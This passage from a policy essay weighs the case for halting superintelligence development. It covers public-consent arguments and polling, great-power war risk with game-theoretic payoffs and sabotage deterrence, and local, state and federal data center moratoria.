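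Many signers hold other premises. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which covers only the first condition. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, came closer to the second condition. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," he said in the press release (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

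The statement supports a ban on superintelligence and leaves most AI development alone. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, notes that people who think superintelligence is many years away should expect the ban to have little effect for now. How much the ban would restrict depends on how soon companies come close to superintelligence and how cautiously regulators decide what might qualify.

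### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, a broader coalition met in New Orleans to ratify 33 principles, which the institute published in March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). One principle repeats the prohibition on superintelligence with both conditions. Another, on democratic authority, requires democratic support for any decision about how AI will change work and public life, and rules out "unilateral corporate or government decree". The declaration lists this principle under avoiding concentrated power, separately from the principles on keeping AI under control. Taken literally, the principle would stop a president from either approving superintelligence or halting AI by executive order.

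The next principle concerns lock-in, a situation that is very hard to reverse. It requires that AI development not severely limit humanity's future options or irreversibly limit people's agency over their future. This helps with the question of whether public silence counts as consent, because voters can normally correct a bad decision at the next election, but not if the decision has taken away their power to do so.

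Organizations endorsing the declaration include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed it. Their reasons differ widely. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. A union is more likely to worry about its members' jobs.

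The principles' vagueness made agreement easier. Signatories endorse only their "spirit", and in *New Poll* (2026) the Project Liberty Institute adds that some provisions on liability and competition will need elaboration. But a demand for consent is also unusually easy to share, because people can agree to hold a vote even if they expect to vote on opposite sides. A teachers' union and an evangelical church may want very different futures, yet each would rather argue about them in public than let a company decide.

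### What the polls measure

Several of the polls on a halt come from organizations with a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute released the Bryson Gillette survey alongside its statement and ran *New Poll* to test the declaration's principles. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), generally favors more oversight. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked voters about the Sanders-Casar bill, as Common Dreams reported. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) come from a survey company and a university, which have less reason to want a particular result. All six polls surveyed Americans.

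| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% favor, 16% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette | September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | How should companies develop superhuman AI, if at all? | 64% never, or only once confirmed safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
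| Future of Life Institute | February 2026, 1,004 likely voters | Agree or disagree with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Choose between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
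| Quinnipiac University | September 2026, adults | Which of four options on the pace of development comes closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Unease about the pace of AI is steady. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported in February that 63 percent thought AI was moving too fast, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64 percent in October, from an AP-NORC poll. Support for a halt is much less steady and depends mostly on the alternative. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory standards to the same ban by 66 percent to 21.

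People who are asked only about a pause may support it to show that they want the government to do something. When pollsters also offer a milder measure, support for a halt falls to between 20 and 30 percent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Voters are in effect applying the fourth step of the argument for a halt, which is to check whether a milder measure would be enough.

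The 21 percent probably understates support for a narrower ban, because that question covered everything more powerful than today's AI. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8 percent disagreed. Some people will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, so true support is likely to be lower, but that tendency is unlikely to explain a margin of ten to one.

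The Bryson Gillette poll is also an imperfect guide to the views of people who reject the idea of a sudden takeover. Before asking about superhuman AI, the pollsters told respondents that many researchers expect it to follow expert-level AI rapidly, perhaps within weeks. Few respondents believed the jump would be that quick. Respondents also rated the replacement of human decision-making (65 percent) and the concentration of power (65 percent) about as highly as human extinction (66 percent) as reasons not to build superhuman AI.

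None of this shows that most people reject the change itself. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down the 64 percent. Thirty percent of adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while 34 percent would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The 34 percent are withholding consent because of the risk. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public might accept it fairly easily. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people whether they would want the technology if it were safe.

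Anyone who argues for a halt on the basis of public consent also has to accept what the public wants. In these polls, Americans want strict rules for AI in general and no superintelligence until it is safe. This supports the Statement on Superintelligence reasonably well, but it is a weak case for stopping everything beyond today's models.

### Objections from politics and history

Americans can already give or refuse consent by electing a government. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the Sanders-Casar bill faces long odds in Congress and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. The opposition is not rushing to campaign on a halt either, as the title of Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) shows. If elected politicians decline to act, perhaps the public has consented.

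A legislature that never votes on a question hasn't approved anything. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026, 65 percent of respondents and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Voters dislike plenty of government inaction without making it illegitimate, but the argument from consent is stronger for changes that later governments can't undo. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, partly because an amendment is so hard to reverse. An irreversible transformation could reasonably require at least an explicit vote.

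A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's article asked whether any technology, "from fire to the printing press" to cellphones, had ever met the statement's conditions. Cars, for example, took over the streets without pedestrians' consent. Requiring public approval for every invention would have delayed many good ones, so the requirement makes sense only for technologies that have unusually broad effects and are hard to undo.

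Governments have sometimes asked the public whether to use a technology, however. In 1978, 50.5 percent of Austrian voters opposed opening the completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Many countries have restricted human cloning on both moral and safety grounds. Cars spread over decades, and cities that disliked the result could close streets to them. Whether superintelligence would allow that kind of correction is again a question about irreversibility.

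The statement's wording has also drawn criticism. Ball called it counterproductive and argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that child labor laws are far easier to implement. He again worried most about how anyone could do the necessary safety research under a ban. He said he would have stayed silent if the signers had simply asked for superintelligence never to be built.

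Tegmark is right about petitions, but a law would have to define "strong" public buy-in. If it means 51 percent in an opinion poll, companies could meet it with a good advertising campaign. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, recalls hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The Future of Life Institute also advertises, with a campaign of up to $8 million. If buy-in means near-unanimity, a small minority could prolong the prohibition forever.

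Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, and they can't consent for anybody else. American companies have no better claim to do so, yet they would be changing life in Kenya and Peru without asking anyone there. Giving every country a veto would amount to a permanent ban, so the realistic standard is probably a treaty that many legislatures have ratified. A halt in one country also does little for its own citizens if a foreign company builds superintelligence anyway. Americans disagree about whether to work with other countries on AI. In a survey by Fox News (2026), about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate with them and about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted to act independently.

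### What would count as consent

The simplest procedure is for the legislature to pass a law expressly permitting the development of superintelligence. Lawmakers can hold hearings and attach conditions, and voters can vote them out afterwards. But lawmakers are open to lobbying, and the public may not trust them on this subject. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found little agreement among American voters about who should regulate AI. Respondents to the Bryson Gillette survey preferred that international scientific organizations and national regulators make the decisions. Experts can judge whether a system is safe, but they have no special authority to decide whether people should want it.

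A referendum puts the question to all voters, although the United States has no national referendum process. The threshold can decide the outcome. In 2005, 57.7 percent of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system, but the proposal failed because it needed 60 percent. A referendum also reduces a complicated choice to yes or no, and most voters have little time to study it.

Citizens' assemblies are meant to give ordinary people time to study an issue. Members are chosen by lot and hear from experts and advocates before making recommendations. Ireland used one to consider its near-total ban on abortion. The 99 members recommended a far more liberal law than many politicians had expected, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. The members had deliberated on the question, but they could not claim the authority to decide it for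 the country, so that authority had to come from the referendum.

Surveying people after briefing them is a cheaper version of the same idea. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland briefed 1,202 Americans on lethal autonomous weapons and gave them the best arguments for and against a treaty to ban them. Experts on both sides had checked the material. Of those surveyed, 74 percent then favored the treaty, down from 81 percent in 2024. Researchers could test opinion on superintelligence in this way before a government committed to a vote, ideally asking separately about the risk and about the change.

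People should also be able to change their minds. Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear power stations in 1990 and declined to extend it in 2003. They could change course because a country can still build a power station after waiting ten years. A vote to go ahead with superintelligence might not be reversible, which is a good reason to require a larger majority for going ahead than for waiting.

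## Avoiding war between great powers as a reason to halt

Voters can decide what AI their own country builds but have no control over its rivals. If a rival's AI project looks threatening enough, a government might sabotage it or bomb its data centers, and the rival might retaliate. A halt that bound both countries could prevent a war that started this way.

### Why AI might start a war

Nuclear powers rarely fight each other directly, largely because each could retaliate after an attack. AI might take that ability away. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI could locate submarines, track mobile missile launchers or make missile defenses far better. A country with 600 warheads, roughly China's arsenal in 2025, would have 30 left if an attack destroyed 95 percent of them, and a good enough defense might stop those.

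A government that saw this coming would have a reason to act first. Put simply, attacking the rival's project makes sense if

chance the attack works × chance the rival would otherwise gain dominance × loss if it did > cost of attacking.

Suppose a government counts domination by its rival as a loss of 100 and thinks an attack has a 60 percent chance of preventing it. If it thinks the rival has a 50 percent chance of gaining dominance, it should accept a loss of up to 30 from attacking. If it thinks the chance is 5 percent, it should accept a loss of only 3. Secret sabotage might bring a loss that small, but a missile strike on a nuclear power could easily bring one of more than 100. War is therefore more likely to start from sabotage that escalates than from a planned first strike.

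Halting frontier AI removes a great power's motive to attack a rival that is about to gain dominance, but only if the rivals halt together. A country that halted alone would have a reason to attack the one that continued.

This argument does not depend on misalignment. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a country could lose control of its AI, but they argue that a rival in control of a very powerful system would also threaten other countries' survival.

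Nuclear history is somewhat reassuring. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't attack the Soviet Union to stay ahead. In the early 1960s it considered crippling China's nuclear program and decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. But a Soviet or Chinese bomb threatened to end an American advantage, whereas a rival's AI might leave a country defenseless, which is a much stronger reason to attack.

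### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, call their account of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each great power would threaten to disable any AI project through which a rival sought dominance, so no country would try. The threatened actions would start with spying and secret interference in training, then rise to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes.

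Hendrycks and colleagues think countries are already in roughly this position, because large data centers are easy to hit. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could raise its cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the dangerous abilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. It also rejects a crash program to build superintelligence first, because satellites would spot it and China might attack it. The paper proposes that the great powers agree on what each level of sabotage means and put data centers far from cities. It also recommends improving cyberattacks so that nobody needs missiles, using inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary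 AI services, keeping advanced chips away from terrorists, and making more chips at home.

If this worked, it would delay superintelligence, so it resembles a halt that countries enforce with threats instead of a treaty. But it has several weaknesses as a way of keeping the peace. An AI project, unlike a nuclear launch, crosses no obvious line as it becomes dangerous. Spies would have to judge how close it was, and their government might attack too early or too late. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting these thresholds among their "wicked problems", which have no clear test of success.

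Hendrycks and colleagues favor cyberattacks that leave few traces, but a developer that blames a failed training run on a software bug won't learn that a rival is prepared to stop it. An obvious attack is a better deterrent but also more provocative.

Sabotaging a rival's AI projects may not achieve much. The model for such attacks is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A country that relied on sabotage would have to keep attacking, and each attack could start a war.

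A treaty with inspections could be safer than this. Hendrycks and colleagues' case against a moratorium depends heavily on the lack of any way to check compliance, yet their own plan includes inspections. If inspectors can tell a threatening project from a harmless one, they can also help enforce a halt.

### When halting beats racing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask whether two selfish countries would ever choose to halt. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

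In their model, each country either races toward superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it builds, which harms both countries equally. A country's payoff is

*P*(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + *P*(lose) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*].

Here *s* is the chance that the country's AI would be safe (0.85 if it races, 1 if it halts), and *s*′ is the corresponding chance for its rival's AI. *C* is the cost of losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing).

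This example uses two equally capable countries and *W* = 1. A country that races alone wins 82 percent of the time at the lower level of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues consider. If *C* is 3, its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3) = 0.33. The first two payoff columns below use their formula. Their model has no outcome for war, so the last column assumes a 10 percent chance of war whenever either country races, and that war lowers each country's payoff by 5.

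| Payoff to one country | *C* = 3 | *C* = 0 | *C* = 0, with a risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| It halts alone | −0.19 | 0.18 | −0.32 |
| Both race | −0.03 | 0.43 | −0.08 |

When *C* is 3, a country does better by halting if its rival halts (0.50 against 0.33) and by racing if its rival races (−0.03 against −0.19), so each will halt if it trusts the other to do so. When *C* is 0, racing is better whatever the rival does, even though both countries would be better off if both halted. Adding the risk of war makes halting the better choice again for a country whose rival halts.

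So fear of war can replace fear of losing control as a reason to halt. Setting *C* to 0 still leaves some risk of misalignment, because a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of gaining nothing. But even if war were the only risk of racing, racing alone would yield 0.32, still less than 0.50.

Without war in the model, equal rivals race if *C* is below about 1.6. If *C* is above about 8.9, each halts even if the other doesn't. Between those values, the outcome depends on trust. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives less advantage. A country that is behind is harder to persuade to halt than the leader, since a joint halt preserves its rival's lead.

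The model is limited because countries choose only once and can't continue development with stronger safety measures, the milder policy that a halt would have to improve on. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as evidence. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so governments' concern can also fall.

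The halt in this model is also temporary. One country still builds superintelligence in the end, and if the loser gets nothing, it has a reason to attack as the winner gets close. A halt meant to prevent war therefore needs an exit condition that addresses the balance of power between the countries, not only alignment. The countries could agree to share control of the technology, or wait until each could protect its nuclear deterrent from AI.

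### What if progress is slow?

The argument depends on leaders believing that AI will give one country a decisive advantage, which is largely a belief about how fast AI will improve. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead matters much more if progress keeps accelerating, but with steady progress it probably isn't enough for one country to disarm a nuclear power. People who doubt that AI will improve fast should therefore doubt this reason for a halt, but anyone who expects fast progress can accept it even if they think AI will stay obedient.

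Leaders could go to war over this belief even if it were false. But inspections and better information about what AI can do might correct a false belief with far less sacrifice than a halt would require.

It isn't clear that either the American or the Chinese government now believes AI will give one side a decisive advantage. AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that both see AI as critical to their economic and military competitiveness, but many technologies are critical without being decisive. Roll Call reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He may not have meant that AI would be decisive, because he uses "superintelligence" as a name for all AI, thinking that "artificial" makes it sound fake. He also said America was ahead "by a lot", and a country that expects to win has little reason to attack. China's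 fears matter more here, but they are hard to infer from its leaders' public statements.

Slow progress would give a threatened country time to respond. In 1983, President Reagan announced a program to shoot down nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders were alarmed, but the program would have taken years to build, so they could plan countermeasures and negotiate. A country facing gradual improvement in a rival's AI could likewise add missiles or make its submarines harder to find.

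A halt on training would leave some danger. Armed forces that rely on AI might make decisions too fast for diplomats to intervene, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be hard to trace, so a country could retaliate against the wrong enemy. As with job losses, a halt might come too late to prevent either problem. Narrower agreements would help more. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses that could have undermined deterrence, and it lasted for 30 years without stopping missile research in general. A similar treaty could restrict AI systems for tracking submarines, and another could keep AI from launching nuclear weapons.

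### Cheating and enforcement

Neither country will halt if it expects the other to cheat, but inspections don't have to be perfect. In the example with *C* = 3, a country should halt if it thinks there is at least a 48 percent chance that its rival will too. If *C* is only 2, that chance has to be at least 79 percent. Inspections have to be better when leaders are less afraid of the consequences of a race.

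Finke considers a treaty whose members can't shut down each other's AI, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. He points out that a good reputation is worth most if countries with advanced AI keep gaining from trade with countries that lack it. A country that expected to dominate everyone else might not care about its reputation, and it would also have the most to gain from cheating.

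Even an honest withdrawal from a treaty could be dangerous. Finke recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. The right to withdraw protects members if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up, but the notice period would also give a frightened rival four months to decide whether to attack.

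At worst, enforcing the halt could cause the war it was meant to prevent. The MIRI draft treaty, for example, would commit its members to something like a defensive military alliance against anyone building superintelligence. Suppose an AI race carries a 10 percent chance of war, and a halt carries a 20 percent chance of a serious violation. If a quarter of such violations lead to war, the halt lowers the chance of war to 5 percent. If half of them do, the chance is 10 percent, the same as in the race.

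In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it didn't have. North Korea left the nuclear nonproliferation treaty the same year and later tested a bomb, but no country invaded it. A government's decision to attack can depend more on how dangerous the target is than on how good the evidence is. Governments that suspected China or the United States of breaking a halt would probably do better to resume their own AI work than to attack, though the threat of resuming might not deter a country with a large lead.

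Shared off-switches might allow enforcement without violence. Finke describes proposals for members to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any of them could stop development by withholding its key. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest joint off-switches. But each country would be giving a rival control over some of its most valuable machines, so it would need to be very sure that the rival couldn't abuse that control. Finke doesn't assume that such a system will be ready.

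### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments were discussing AI in late 2026, but not a halt. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

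Earlier that month, Trump had played down the need to check AI's development and argued that winning the race would help with the risks (ABC13 Houston, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). When he met Xi again in Shenzhen in November, he opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control.

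That is almost the reverse of what the game predicts, since the country that is behind should be more eager to race. But Xi asked for coordination, not a halt, and China gives up little by talking. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but their stated belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

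The United States and China have made more progress on narrower measures. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account mentions human control of AI but no agreement about military operations (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Such a rule might also allow an officer to approve whatever the AI recommended.

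Meanwhile the race continued. Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips a few days before the Shenzhen meeting. In Congress, the Sanders-Casar bill would direct officials to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. Roll Call reports that Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. He is asking for less than a ban, but the two governments would probably have to agree to this first, because neither is likely to accept a halt it can't check.

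## Data center moratoria over electricity, water and grid strain

Hundreds of American towns and counties have already halted data center construction, while an AI treaty between the United States and China remains a distant prospect. Residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and these concerns do not depend on what the AI can do.

### What a data center does to its neighbors

The average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts of electricity, so a 100-megawatt data center running at full load uses about as much as 83,000 homes. Demand in the busiest hour of the year matters most, because a utility needs enough power plants and lines to meet it, even if some sit idle the rest of the time. Deseret News (2026) describes a plan for 40,000 acres of western Utah that would eventually draw 9 gigawatts, far more than the state uses at its peak. Such plans often shrink or disappear,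 and developers sometimes request power in several places for one project. Still, Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state* reports that data center requests to connect to New York's grid totaled nearly 12 gigawatts in May 2026.

Whether a data center raises household electricity bills depends on how much it costs to expand the grid to serve it. Suppose 500,000 households share a utility's fixed costs of $300 million a year, or $600 each. A new data center uses a fifth of the electricity and pays a fifth of the fixed costs. If serving it adds $50 million a year to those costs, it pays $70 million and each household's share falls to $560. If serving it adds $150 million, it pays only $90 million and each household's share rises to $720.

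Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in 2025 that states where demand had grown faster tended to have smaller increases in electricity prices. But PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, was running short of spare power plants. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough capacity for 2025–26 to data centers. That is about $140 per person, though businesses pay part of it.

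Fortune (2026) cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. Wholesale power makes up perhaps half of a household's bill, so a family paying $150 a month would pay roughly $5 to $22 more.

Water use varies even more. Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. But Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that most data centers there used no more water than a large office building. Cooling systems that recirculate water use much less of it but usually need more electricity.

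Data center cooling fans can make a constant hum. Backup generators usually burn diesel, but they run only during tests and power cuts. A company that can't wait for a grid connection may generate its own power all day. In 2025, environmental campaigners photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis, and the county later issued a permit for 15. Generating power on site spares other customers some of the cost of the grid, but it can leave those living nearest with dirtier air.

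### How a town stops a data center

Towns control zoning, the rules on what people may build where. Under a typical moratorium, the council stops accepting or approving data center applications for six months or a year while its staff write rules on noise, water and distance from homes. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a temporary building moratorium does not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Projects that already have permits can usually go ahead.

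Lysander, a town near Syracuse, New York, adopted a six-month data center moratorium in May 2026. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*, more than 350 residents came to the meeting to oppose a proposed 300-megawatt data center on 120 acres, and the board's vote was unanimous. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban.

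On November 3, voters around the country chose restrictions or bans in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centers. A 25-megawatt limit allows ordinary data centers but rules out the huge sites that companies use to train frontier models.

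Counts of local moratoria differ widely. In August, Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported that the National League of Cities had found at least 76 local governments that had adopted or attempted one, though the league's list was not exhaustive. In October, Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported nearly 500, including bans, while Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gave a figure of more than 300. The total was probably in the hundreds, up from the roughly 100 that Sen. Bernie Sanders' office counted in March.

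### What the states did in 2026

Maine's legislature approved what would have been the first statewide moratorium on data centers, covering projects over 20 megawatts. The pause would have given officials time to study the effects on the grid and on communities, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'*, O'Connor (2026) found emails showing that a developer had collected local letters of support to make the veto easier to defend.

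In June, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a narrower pause by executive order, which made New York the first state with a moratorium of this kind. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the order stops discretionary environmental permits for sites able to use 50 megawatts or more, with exemptions for some uses such as medical care and education. The pause lasts until the state finishes studying the industry's effects. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

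Texas matters more to the industry because it is the largest American market. The state began auditing its queue for grid connections in August, and on September 21 Governor Greg Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026) describes the extension as part of an escalating effort before the November election. Two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, 2026). The state's environmental agency replied that it was complying (Foxhall, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, 2026). The agency had resumed reviewing permits by November 18 (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026), ending the freeze after about eight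 weeks.

In October, Oregon stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centers until July 2027. South Dakota rejected a moratorium and instead passed a law that makes large data centers cover their own costs and lets local governments block them. Vermont's governor vetoed data center regulations that stopped short of a pause, though one of his deputies later urged Congress to pass similar ones (Robinson, 2026, *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*).

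### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data center bill would apply to the whole country. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors.

The U.S. Senate text of the bill defines data centers more broadly than the 20-megawatt threshold people often cite. It covers a site of any size used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also covers any site over 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses liquid cooling. Racks of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so this second test identifies buildings designed for AI even if the owner claims another use. It could also cover a weather-forecasting supercomputer.

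Under the bill, construction or upgrading may not "commence or proceed", so work would stop even on half-finished sites. The bill doesn't define upgrading, but its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old racks with better ones would probably count. If replacements were allowed and chips did 40 percent more computing per watt each year, three years of replacements would nearly triple how much computing an existing building could do. Without replacements, companies could still get more from the chips they had by improving their algorithms.

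The export rule is meant to stop companies from building abroad instead. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires Congress to pass. Those laws cover matters from product approval to union jobs, so the rule would at first block exports to almost every country, including close allies. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, so the rule would have large gaps unless the Commerce Department applied it to those chips.

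The freeze ends only when Congress passes one or more laws that expressly lift it and meet a list of conditions. Fewer than half of those conditions address the usual local complaints.

| What the laws must ensure | Would clean power and full payment of costs be enough? |
|---|---|
| The federal government approves AI products before release | No |
| Policies prevent job displacement and share the wealth from AI with the public | No |
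| New data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills | Yes |
| They don't worsen climate change or harm the environment | Mostly |
| Affected communities can approve or reject them | No |
| They receive no government subsidies | Yes |
| They create union jobs with strong labor standards | No |

Several of these conditions would be hard to meet literally. Almost any large building does some harm to the environment, and no law can guarantee that AI never displaces a worker. But Congress itself would decide when it had done enough, and it could repeal the freeze at any time. The practical danger is a deadlock in which neither the new laws nor repeal can win a majority.

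The bill mentions human extinction only in its findings, which explain the law's purpose but don't forbid anything. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". The closest operative language is in the first condition, which requires that approved products not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". A regulator could read that phrase as covering extinction, but it could equally mean lasting damage to democracy. The phrase appears in the Senate announcement, but the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has "long-term economic and social stability" in its place. The sponsors fear for humanity's survival, but the freeze and its exit conditions would work the same way without that fear.

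### Whether these freezes slow frontier AI

Local moratoria have barely slowed the industry. In September, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated from a project-by-project check that local restrictions covered areas with about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity but delayed only 1.5 gigawatts. By October, it put the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts out of 21, across three projects, not counting the Texas permit freeze. It expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that most of the affected projects already had legal protection or didn't need the blocked permit until after the pause ended.

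These figures leave out projects that developers abandoned or never proposed. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that local opposition led to at least 25 cancellations in 2025, up from six the year before. Those projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. Some of that capacity has probably moved elsewhere, since companies that lose a site usually still want the computing power.

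Shortages also delay data centers. In February 2026, Axios reported in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* that as many as half of the world's projects due that year could be late, partly because power and grid equipment are scarce. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes a similar claim about American projects and says the claim spread without anyone checking the individual filings.

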